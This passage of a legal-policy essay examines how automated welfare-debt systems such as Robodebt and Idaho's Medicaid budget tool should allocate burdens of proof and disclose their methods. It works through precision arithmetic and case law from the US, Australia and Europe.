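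An agency could apply the rule directly to a program's score, as designers of other automated systems already do. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), for example, uses the same formula to decide which donated kidneys should stay in the usual allocation sequence. But the score must be calibrated, meaning that three-quarters of the people who score 75 percent were overpaid. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) makes calibration a condition of the rule and assumes that the base rate has not changed since the model was trained. A program trained on people investigators already suspected would probably fail both conditions once the agency ran it on everybody.

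### Who should carry the risk of a mistake

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly, without the algebra, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Texas Supreme Court required the state to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. Chief Justice Burger, writing for every justice who took part, held that the Constitution required clear and convincing proof.

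Burger observed that private parties in a dispute over money share the risk of error roughly equally. But he thought it wrong to make a person "share equally with society the risk of error" if a mistake could injure that person much more than it could harm the state. In the formula, C1 is then larger than C2, so the threshold has to be above 50 percent.

The Court declined to require the criminal standard because psychiatrists could seldom meet it, and leaving a seriously ill person untreated also does harm. Burger also thought that doctors and relatives would have continuing opportunities to get a wrongful commitment corrected. Correction matters for debts too, because a wrong debt that the agency refunds within a month does far less harm than one that someone is still paying off years later.

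*Addington* probably does not give the café worker a constitutional right to a higher standard, since she stands to lose $2,300, not her liberty. She would have a better argument if the agency accused her of lying. Burger noted that some jurisdictions demand stronger proof of fraud even in civil cases, because a false finding damages a person's reputation. The reasoning in *Addington* is useful to legislators even where the Constitution doesn't require a higher standard, because a sum that is several weeks' income to the worker is hardly noticeable in an agency's budget.

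*Second-Best Fairness* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2023) reports large experiments in the United States and Norway. Most people were more concerned about giving others less than they deserve than about giving them more, although views differed substantially between the countries and across the political spectrum. This is some evidence for setting C1 above C2, but it doesn't establish a ratio. The calculations below use three to one.

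### What a flag proves

A flag's precision depends on the base rate (b), the false-positive rate (f), and the detection rate (d), which is the share of overpaid people whom the system flags:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of people checked whom the system flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. Medical screening uses the same calculation, and *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives its terms for a program that detects an irregular heartbeat.

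In an invented example, an agency runs a program on 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, were overpaid. The program flags 90 percent of the overpaid recipients (18,000 people) and 5 percent of the other 980,000 (49,000 people). Its precision, the share of flagged people who were overpaid, is 18,000 out of 67,000, or 27 percent.

So almost three in four flagged people owe nothing, although the program catches 90 percent of the overpaid and correctly clears 95 percent of everyone else. The agency would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent to reach a precision of 50 percent, and to about 0.6 percent to reach 75 percent.

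Kaplow shows the same effect with evidence that wrongdoers are twice as likely as innocent people to generate. If equal numbers of each come before a tribunal, two in three of the people with that evidence against them are wrongdoers. If 20 wrongdoers and 100 innocent people come before it, only two in seven are.

At 27 percent, a tribunal that knew the figures and had only the flag as evidence should decide for the person under any of the usual standards of proof, whichever side bears the burden of persuasion. That burden matters only when the evidence is close to balanced. People lose such cases because they don't answer the letter, they can't find the payslips, or the tribunal presumes that the flag is correct. The comparison should therefore be about who has to find the evidence.

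### Comparing the allocations

Suppose first that each flagged person must disprove the debt, and that one in five of those wrongly flagged succeeds. Wrong findings then stand in 39,200 of the 49,000 wrongly flagged cases, including every case where the person never appeals.

Now suppose that the agency must check wage records before it claims anything. The check clears 90 percent of the wrong flags, leaving 4,900 wrong findings. It also loses 10 percent of the right ones, perhaps because an employer has closed, so the agency misses 1,800 real overpayments. (The program never flagged another 2,000 overpaid people, and the agency misses them either way.)

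To compare these results, suppose a missed overpayment costs $1,000, a wrong finding costs $3,000, and each check costs $50. These figures are also invented. The agency's third option is to drop the flags altogether.

| What happens after a flag | Wrong findings that stand | Flagged overpayments missed | Cost of mistakes | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person must disprove it | 39,200 | 0 | $117.6 million | $117.6 million |
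| The agency must check records | 4,900 | 1,800 | $16.5 million | $19.9 million |
| The agency drops it | 0 | 18,000 | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |

Making the person disprove the flag is by far the worst choice, even though the table leaves out hearings and the time people spend looking for papers. Putting the burden on the agency would be as expensive only if each check cost about $1,500. The weighting hardly matters either. If a wrong finding counts as no worse than a missed overpayment, putting the burden on the person costs $39.2 million, while putting it on the agency costs about $10 million with checks.

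The last row shows that, at three to one, dropping every flag does slightly less harm than checking them all. After the checks, 16,200 correct findings and 4,900 wrong ones remain, a precision of 77 percent. This is barely above the 75 percent threshold, so pursuing these debts gains too little to justify the checks. A sensible agency would check only the larger debts, or improve the program before running it again. If the person has to disprove the flag, the agency has much less reason to ask whether the flag was worth pursuing.

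In a different population, putting the burden on the person does less harm. Suppose the agency selected a million people because employers had reported wages that they hadn't declared. Of these, 40 percent were overpaid, and the false-positive rate is only 0.5 percent. The program flags 360,000 people correctly and 3,000 wrongly, a precision of 99 percent. If the person bears the burden, 2,400 wrong findings stand. If the agency bears it, only 300 do, but the agency misses 36,000 overpayments. Putting the burden on the agency therefore prevents 2,100 wrong findings but raises the cost of mistakes from $7.2 million to $36.9 million, before the agency pays for 363,000 checks. To reverse this result, a wrong finding would have to be more than 17 times as bad as a missed overpayment, which exceeds Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

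Much of this depends on how many correct findings the checks lose. If better records cut that loss from 10 percent to 1 percent, mistakes would cost $4.5 million with the burden on the agency, less than with the burden on the person. But the checks would still cost about $18 million, so putting the burden on the person would remain cheaper overall.

### Why an average can mislead

The false-positive rate of 0.5 percent is an average, and a systematic error may fall almost entirely on one group. Suppose the program spreads yearly earnings evenly over fortnights, as Robodebt did, and 2,500 of its 3,000 wrong flags fall on a group of 10,000 blameless people with irregular earnings. Their false-positive rate is 25 percent, while the rate for all other blameless people is below 0.1 percent. Suppose another 1,000 people with irregular earnings really were overpaid, and the program flags 900 of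 them.

Within this group, 900 of 3,400 flags are right, a precision of 26 percent, compared with 99 percent for the whole population. At the same prices and success rates as before, making these people disprove their flags costs $6 million, while making the agency check them costs about $1 million. A legislature that relied on the 99 percent figure would choose a rule that suited most people but was badly wrong for the café worker.

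*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) discusses a hypothetical welfare system in which an irregular work history is a sign that someone is vulnerable, but errors in that history can also do them the most damage. The paper recommends measuring separately how often false positives fall on vulnerable groups and how much harm they do.

The success rates in the example are also too high for this group. A person whose only surviving record is a yearly total can't show what she earned in each fortnight, so fewer than one in five may succeed. If the agency's staff rely on that same total, they will clear nobody. They can clear 90 percent of wrong flags only if they use independent evidence, such as payslips or bank statements.

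Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on whether the errors share a cause. Evidence that averaging fails for irregular earners is relevant to all 2,500 wrong flags. The agency could investigate the method once and use the result in every case. If the people wrongly flagged must prove the defect, each of them may have to pay an expert for the same analysis.

### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

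In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) ask how courts can settle disputes at the lowest cost. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides can obtain the same decisive evidence and already know what it shows. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it helps their case, and the opponent presents nothing. The court gets the right answer whichever side has the burden, so the burden affects only how much the parties spend.

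Hay and Spier would therefore put the burden on the plaintiff when the chance that the claim is true, multiplied by the plaintiff's cost of proving it, is less than the chance that it is false, multiplied by the defendant's cost of disproving it. They use this rule to explain why someone sued over a debt has to prove he paid, since he can easily produce a receipt.

In the population with a 2 percent base rate, on cost alone, the agency should do the checking only if a check costs less than about 73 percent of what disproof would cost the person. The formula seems to favour putting the burden on the agency even when its cost is up to 2.7 times the person's, because only 27 percent of flagged debts are real. But that figure counts the agency's costs only in the 18,000 cases where it is right. An agency usually doesn't know what the payslips will show, so it has to look in all 67,000. An agency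 that can get payroll data electronically may easily stay under the 73 percent limit, but one that has to trace the owner of a café that closed years ago may not.

For automated debts, the model's most doubtful assumption is that anyone who needs to present evidence will do so. If all 49,000 wrongly flagged people disproved their debts, no wrong findings would stand, and putting the burden of proof on the person would do the least harm of any rule in the table. People will reasonably reach different answers depending on how easily they think blameless people can clear themselves.

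### How a burden changes behaviour beforehand

Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, the burden of proof doesn't affect how carefully people behave if the legal duty is set at an efficient level. They don't claim this always holds in practice, and the U.S. Supreme Court had taken a different view in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California gave veterans a property-tax exemption but made them swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. If an assessor doubted a veteran's oath, the veteran had to prove it was true. Justice Brennan wrote that a man who must prove that his conduct was lawful "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than he would if the state had to prove it unlawful.

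*Speiser* was about free speech, and the Court accepted that taxpayers may ordinarily bear the burden. But a benefit recipient can react in much the same way. If she knows she may have to produce payslips nine years later, she may turn down irregular shifts or not claim at all.

Kaplow calls this chilling, and weighs it against deterrence, the wrongdoing prevented by the threat of a penalty. In his main analysis, the best threshold depends on how many harmful acts would be deterred by lowering it slightly, how many harmless acts would be discouraged, and how much is gained or lost in each case. The chance that this particular person did wrong plays almost no direct role. Fairly weak evidence may be enough when the harm is serious and there is little innocent activity to discourage, but the tribunal should insist on very strong evidence when the harm is small and many innocent people might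 be put off.

Error counts can mislead when used to judge a system. A higher standard of proof can increase the number of wrongful findings, because more innocent people go ahead with an activity such as claiming benefits, and some of them end up before a tribunal. If an agency's rules frighten shift workers away from claiming, its wrong findings will fall and its precision may rise, but neither change would mean that it was treating people better.

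Kaplow's argument limits the simple formula more for some decisions than for others. He accepts that weighing the good and harm each outcome would do works fairly well for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence. Stopping a benefit or refusing a visa is partly that kind of decision. For past debts, deterrence matters to the extent that people could have avoided the overpayment. It is important if the agency says a recipient hid her earnings, but much less important if she reported them honestly and a program later misread them. Kaplow also admits that the figures his approach requires are hard to get.

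Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the greatest incentive to behave well if the other bears the burden of proof. If so, making the agency prove that a recipient concealed income would both protect her and encourage honest reporting. But by the same reasoning, she would have to prove that the agency designed its program carelessly, which she can't do without access to the program.

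The burden probably affects agencies more than recipients. In the 2 percent example, an agency that makes people disprove their flags ends up with 57,200 debts, of which 39,200 are not owed. If the debts are similar in size, more than two-thirds of the money it recovers was not owed, yet its annual report will show recoveries of more than three times the genuine amount. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that we should suspect an agency of serving its own interests when its system makes far more errors of one type than the other without a good social reason.

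It is therefore worth finding out who bears the losses from any such system's mistakes and how the agency measures success. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, records both. It distinguishes programs that agencies justify by money saved or violations detected from those they justify by people reached or harm prevented. It gives its top grade for appeals only where the state bears the losses from errors.

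If the agency must check every flag, reducing false positives saves it money. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 2 percent would eliminate 29,400 checks and save nearly $1.5 million at $50 per check.

### Whether to put a price on a right

Some lawyers object to calculations like these on principle. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe concluded that courts should not generally use mathematical methods, even if they made trials much more accurate, because they would conflict too badly with other important values.

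Ligertwood imagines a man with a bad record, no job and no family who stands trial for burglary after a spate of break-ins. A jury that applied Kaplan's formula might decide that convicting him wrongly would do little harm, whereas acquitting a serial burglar would do a great deal, and so convict him on slight evidence. An agency could reason the same way about a claimant with an old debt on her file. Ligertwood argues that a criminal court's job is to find out what happened and apply existing law, with a standard of proof that doesn't vary with the consequences.

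He is less categorical about civil cases. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about adultery, Justice Dixon of the High Court of Australia said that the gravity of a finding's consequences affects whether a court should be satisfied of it. Ligertwood suggests that decision theory might help a judge to set the standard as a question of law, separate from the facts. That answers much of the objection, because a legislature can use estimated costs to choose a rule for a whole class of decisions, and no tribunal then has to decide how much an injustice to a particular claimant would matter. Justice Harlan, in a 1970 opinion that Kaplow quotes, thought that a rational choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes.

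But this doesn't answer the objection that minimizing total harm can justify sacrificing a few people to benefit many. When 40 percent have been overpaid, the rule that does the least total harm leaves 2,100 more people paying debts they don't owe, because protecting them would let 36,000 others keep money they should return. Anyone who believes the state should never collect a debt it can't prove will reject that rule, however carefully an economist chooses the weights.

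A legislature could answer that objection by setting a minimum standard first and using the totals only to choose between rules that meet it. For instance, it could provide that a flag alone never supports a finding against anyone in an identifiable group for which fewer than half of the program's flags are correct. That would protect people with irregular earnings, whose flags are correct only 26 percent of the time, whatever the figures for the whole population.

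## Giving the person what is needed to contest the finding

A rule that protects people with irregular earnings helps the café worker only if she knows that the agency spread her yearly total evenly over the fortnights. If its letter gives only the $2,300 and a payment date, she might spend weeks looking for proof of when she left her course, which has nothing to do with the mistake. A burden of production is fair only if the person who bears it can find out what she has to answer, because otherwise she can lose even when she has a good answer.

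### The constitutional minimum in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Recipients also had a right to timely notice of the reasons and a chance to confront the witnesses against them. The Court repeated a principle from an older case: when government action that seriously injures someone depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can try to show it is untrue. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a report by Brown, Richardson and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that the same reasoning covers cuts in benefits as well as terminations.

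In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, along with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Agencies often cite *Mathews* to justify giving people fewer procedural protections. But the Court trusted the procedure partly because disability recipients could see the information the agency had relied on.

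Two of the three considerations are fairly easy to assess for the café worker. She stands to lose several weeks' income, and the agency can explain its calculation cheaply because its computer already holds the figures. The risk of error is harder to assess, because courts are used to asking whether a particular kind of hearing goes wrong, and here the mistake happens before any hearing.

### The Idaho budget tool

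*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows how a court can apply *Mathews* to software. Adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho's health department in 2012 after it cut what Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes, would spend on their care at home. Each year an assessor scored a person's needs, and software called the budget tool converted the scores into a spending limit. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs. Another participant, Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, had his annual budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012, according to Brown and colleagues.

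The Associated Press (2016) reported that the department first called its formula a trade secret and later offered it to 12 residents if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused. The department also kept the assessors' scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages of the booklet onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A participant could look at the questions and her scores but could not copy them or show them to the hearing officer, so she could not prove that the assessor had added up the scores wrongly.

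Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the tool, they found faults that began with its data. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department started with 3,512 participants' records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software ended up using 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region of the state was badly underrepresented. The department replied that 733 was a statistically adequate sample. Judge Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. He was right to be sceptical, because a large sample doesn't help if the missing records differ from the rest.

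The department knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. The judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He ordered the department to produce four plans within 90 days: to let participants see and use the relevant parts of the booklet, to find each participant a suitable representative, to define the vague "health and safety" test for raising a budget, and to improve the tool and test it regularly.

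The order about representatives matters because disclosure does little for someone who can't use it. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice, and that an appeal took hours of gathering documents, followed by a hearing of two to four hours. When a lawyer asked how the department ensured that people with no one to help them could appeal, its program manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

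### Measuring the risk of error in a system

Under *Mathews*, courts consider the risk of error in the general run of cases, a test well suited to a computer program. The relevant figure is the share of the program's adverse findings that are wrong. The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute. In *Mathews*, the reversal rate was 58.6 percent among certain appealed decisions and 3.3 percent among all decisions, and the Court gave little weight to either figure.

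The same problem arises in Idaho. Staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered by hand. People with bad results had more reason to ask for a review, and a sympathetic reviewer might have raised some budgets that were adequate, so the tool did not necessarily get 62 percent of all budgets wrong. Department officials estimated that 10 to 15 percent of participants had budgets that might be too low, but they had never checked.

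A random sample would be better evidence. Suppose an agency draws 400 of its findings at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and checks each against payslips or other independent records. If 60 prove wrong, the error rate is 15 percent, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way. The agency should also sample separately from any group it has reason to worry about, such as shift workers, because the 400 cases may include very few of them. It should report cases whose records no longer exist as unresolved, not as correct.

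The agency should have to run this test, because only it can draw the sample. If it has never done so, a court should treat that as a reason to require more safeguards, much as Judge Winmill did. Otherwise an agency could keep the demonstrated risk of error low by never testing for errors.

The law professor Danielle Citron saw another difficulty with *Mathews* in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Working out how a program reaches its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. No court would order a $40,000 examination of the café worker's debt program to settle a dispute over $2,300, though the examination would cost only $16 each if divided among 2,500 people with the same wrong flag. A court that applies *Mathews* to one hearing at a time will therefore keep refusing an investigation that is worth its cost.

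Citron also argued that programmers change legal rules when they turn them into code, so an agency makes new policy without the public debate that rulemaking requires. Hearing officers make this worse by assuming that computers don't make mistakes. She proposed that official quality control partly replace the contest between two sides at a hearing. Her remedies included audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision.

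Later writers extended this to other institutions and then began to doubt that procedure was enough. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Frank Pasquale applied it to private credit scores. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should sometimes also hold the software's vendors to constitutional standards. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Citron asked whether an agency that can't explain its own software still has the expertise that justified giving it power. That is a fair question about some systems, but for someone whose appeal is next month, the audit trail is still the most useful of these proposals.

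### Arkansas and the limits of public notice

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient needed. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began allocating the hours with a formula that sorted people into groups. Recipients who sued said the formula cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. One of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, went from 56 paid hours a week to 32, though his cerebral palsy had not changed.

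Disclosure in the litigation exposed faults that no recipient could have found alone. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes, and that a separate coding error for cerebral palsy had miscalculated hundreds of people's hours, mostly by lowering them.

A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's notices had to explain a cut as specifically as was reasonably practicable, with references to the person's assessment, her group and the formula. But he thought it enough that the state had handed over the formula during the lawsuit, and he did not require a general explanation of how it worked. This gives the recipient about the right information, since she can check a specific reason more easily than a formula, but it leaves her advocate with a harder job.

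The state case was decided on Citron's other concern, that the department had changed the rules without telling the public. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula until the department had adopted it properly, a ruling that affected about 8,000 people. The department issued an emergency rule four days later, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that Griffen then again ordered it to stop. The department could not go back to relying on the nurses because the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve a method based on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that June.

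Public comment eventually led the state to overhaul the formula, and the legislature then made the department abandon it. This was a real gain, but it came from political pressure. An agency can consult the public, adopt the same bad formula and still comply with the law. People also don't learn from a consultation why their own hours fell.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. National law can authorise such decisions, as it often does for public agencies, but must provide suitable safeguards. Article 15 entitles people to request and receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

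An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency, SCHUFA, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 probably covers a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow, even if a caseworker signs each decision.

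*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the system had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Member states can restrict these rights for purposes such as tax and social security, so a claimant also has to check national law.

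Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The systems include some used for public benefits and migration. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check how any amendment affects it. Article 86 would probably not help the café worker in any case, because the Act doesn't count a program as AI if it only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a yearly total by 26 is a simple rule of that kind.

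The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, avoided this gap in its *AERIUS* ruling of May 2017. Officials had granted permits using a program called AERIUS, which calculated how much nitrogen farms would deposit on protected nature areas. Because opponents of a permit couldn't challenge a calculation whose assumptions they didn't know, the court held that the authorities must publish the program's choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this reasoning to computer valuations of homes in 2018. For automated debts, the *AERIUS* ruling is the best of these models, because it covers simple programs and doesn't depend on the person knowing what to ask for.

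### What the agency should disclose

The café worker needs six things, in an order that lets her stop as soon as she finds the mistake. Suppose the tax record shows that she earned $13,000 that year.

1. The data used about her: yearly earnings of $13,000, and the fortnights in which she drew the allowance.
2. The source of each item: the tax office's record for that year, with the date on which the agency received it.
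3. The rule or model, with its version: the program divided the total by 26 and treated her as earning $500 in every fortnight.
4. The deciding factor: she owes money only if she earned above the limit while drawing the allowance, and the agency assumed that she did because it spread her earnings evenly.
5. The known error rates: how often the program was wrong in tests, for everyone and for people with irregular earnings, and how the agency found out.
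6. How to correct the record: what evidence the agency accepts, who can change the entry, the deadline, and whether collection stops in the meantime.

The fourth item would help her most. Once she knows that the finding depends on when she earned the money, a bank statement showing wages only in the summer may be enough to rebut it.

The letter should give all six in a page or two of plain language. The test results, audit trail and program belong in a file that she or her adviser can get on request. British courts have sometimes required more than a description. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) recount that in *Eisai* (2008), a drug company obtained a fully executable copy of the model that a public body had used to assess the cost-effectiveness of the company's medicine. In *Savva* (2010), the Court of Appeal required a London council to publish and explain its tool for calculating care budgets,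 though it accepted that giving reasons would be a significant burden. A working copy would help an adviser with many similar clients, who could enter different earnings patterns and see when the program goes wrong.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Vendors have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their work. Judge Winmill thought Idaho could protect the booklet's publisher by disclosing only the scoring pages, under an order restricting their use. Brown and colleagues object that such orders help only people already in litigation and make secrecy seem legitimate. The first objection is strong, because a person needs the information when she is deciding whether to appeal. An agency can answer it by giving the same pages to anyone who receives an adverse decision and signs a promise to limit their use, as Idaho later agreed to do.

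The harder problem is that a vendor can refuse to disclose its materials and leave. Under its settlement, Idaho chose a replacement assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual, though it sold the manual on its website. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) rejected the state's request to keep the manual from participants, because they could not otherwise challenge an assessor's scoring. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. The court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found that the ruling had derailed the settlement, though it held the department in contempt for a different delay. In September 2025, thirteen years after the lawsuit began, the state was still choosing a tool.

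So disclosure had a drawback. But the 2025 decision records that nobody seems to have thought about the manual when choosing the assessment, and a clause in the contract could have settled the matter before Idaho depended on the vendor. Participants had some protection in the meantime. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011 until the new system is ready.

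The other objection is that people will use what they learn to cheat. Idaho's publisher worried that participants would tailor their answers to the test. That worry is plausible for an interview about someone's needs, and more so for a model that picks out suspicious claims. It makes little sense for the café worker, who can't change what she earned nine years ago. An agency may reasonably keep secret the signals that make it open an investigation. But once it uses the system's output as evidence against someone, that person has to be able to see how the system produced it. If the agency wants to keep the method secret, it can use payslips to prove its case instead.

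### What should happen if the agency doesn't disclose

Breaching a duty to disclose needs a consequence, or an agency with a weak case will do better by staying silent. In *Ames* (2018), another case that Maxwell and Tomlinson describe, England's Legal Aid Agency refused to reveal the calculator behind the fee it offered for a defendant's barrister. The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and held the offer invalid. Invalidating the decision is simple and effective, but it would be too blunt to use whenever a file is late or incomplete.

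The person's deadline to answer should not start, and the agency should not collect anything, until she has the six items. If the agency still withholds something important after the tribunal sets a date, it should lose any presumption in its favour, and the tribunal should give the system's output no weight.

Ignoring a secret score is enough when the agency bears the burden of persuasion, because it must then prove the debt by other means or lose. It isn't enough when the person bears that burden. If a secret score helped to disqualify an applicant, she gains little from the tribunal ignoring it, because she still has to prove that she qualifies. The tribunal should then be able to infer that the missing material would have supported her on the point she is trying to prove. It should be able to do the same when an agency has destroyed its records or failed without good reason to keep them,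 or when a contractor holds the evidence, as with the voice recordings withheld from foreign students accused of cheating in English tests.

The agency should be able to rebut the inference. If it finds payslips showing that the café worker earned too much in the fortnights when she drew the allowance, she owes the money, however badly the agency explained its program. Some overpaid people will still keep the money because a clerk lost a file. An agency can limit that loss by saving the six items automatically when the program makes its finding, which costs far less than reconstructing them years later.

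## Proving a welfare debt or benefit fraud

An agency that claims money back or accuses someone of fraud is the side asking for change, so it should ordinarily lose if the evidence is inconclusive. In the 2010s, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all ran systems under which the person lost instead. Australian officials shifted the burden through letters, web pages and staff instructions, without changing the statute.

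### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, had compared recipients' reported earnings with tax records for years. Carney (2018) explains in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* that the comparison turned up about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff pursued only around 7 percent of them, by asking the person for records or using legal powers to get them from employers and banks. Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, largely dropped those inquiries. The department expected to contact about 783,000 people in 2016–17, compared with roughly 20,000 a year before Robodebt.

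The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the program's steps. The program took a person's annual employment income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency invited her to rebut the inference that she had under-reported. If she didn't rebut it, the agency demanded repayment.

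Officials intended this shift. According to *Justice for Robodebt*, the minute sent to the responsible minister in early 2015 listed "the transfer of the obligation on the recipient" among the proposal's features, along with the use of tax data as primary evidence and estimated gross savings of $1.2 billion.

A simplified example with invented rates shows what the averaging did. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses his job, and draws the benefit from January to June, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. His tax record shows income of $26,000 for the year.

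- Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed reduction in benefit: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: $450 × 13 fortnights = $5,850

If he doesn't answer, a 10 percent penalty brings the bill to $6,435. He owes nothing.

Accurate employment dates would have saved him, because the program averaged income over the recorded period of employment and his job ended in December. But Carney notes that some dates in the tax records were unreliable, and that a record could cover a whole year when the person worked only part of it. Even correct dates wouldn't help someone whose shifts varied from week to week.

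### Why an average did not prove a debt

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the same year, drew the same benefit from January to June, and reported no earnings. She owes $5,850. Her tax record also shows $26,000, so the agency can't use it to tell her apart from the man who owes nothing. Carney argues more generally that, for people with variable earnings, the same yearly total is consistent with almost any debt between zero and the amount the agency claims.

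The errors also tended to overstate debts. People mostly claim unemployment benefits when they are out of work, so they earn most of their wages in fortnights when they aren't claiming. Averaging moves some of those wages into the fortnights when they are, where they look like undeclared income. Among the examples Carney cites from a 2017 Ombudsman's report, one debt fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once the agency had the real figures, and debts of $3,777.43 and $5,874.53 disappeared. These were selected cases, so they don't show how common such errors were.

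Carney, a law professor who was also a member of the tribunal that heard these disputes, accepted that under *McDonald* neither side has a formal burden of proof. He argued that an overpayment becomes a debt only where the statute makes it one, so the agency must make a fresh decision that the debt exists. The statute based these benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. If a decision-maker can't tell what that was, the default is no debt. LSJ's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* states more bluntly that Centrelink bears the burden of proof. *McDonald* didn't quite hold that, but the result is the same for someone with no payslips.

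Carney also relied on *Briginshaw*, the 1938 divorce case, to argue that a debt to the state needs stronger evidence, because it carries a stigma and someone applying to join a profession may have to disclose it. This argument seems unnecessary for a debt based only on averaging, since evidence that can't distinguish between the two people in the example should fail the ordinary standard too. It matters more when the agency has better evidence, such as bank deposits for some of the fortnights.

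The government's defence was partly reasonable. The World Socialist Web Site (2020), a hostile source, reports that in November 2019 the minister Stuart Robert said it was "entirely appropriate" to use averaging to tell a citizen that there might be a debt and ask for a response. Carney agreed that a mismatch justified an inquiry and that asking the person first was quick and cheap. But Robert's defence gives a reason only to ask about a debt, not to demand the money when the person doesn't answer.

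On 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five tribunal decisions holding these debts unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. His article explains that the tribunal could declare that there was no debt, but the agency could then lawfully raise a new one, and some people really had been overpaid. He preferred to send the case back with a direction to calculate any overpayment from actual earnings in the relevant fortnights. This put the work of finding the evidence back on the agency, which had the power to demand it. In Carney's experience the agency didn't appeal against such rulings, and it kept averaging everyone else's income.

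### Deanna Amato's debt

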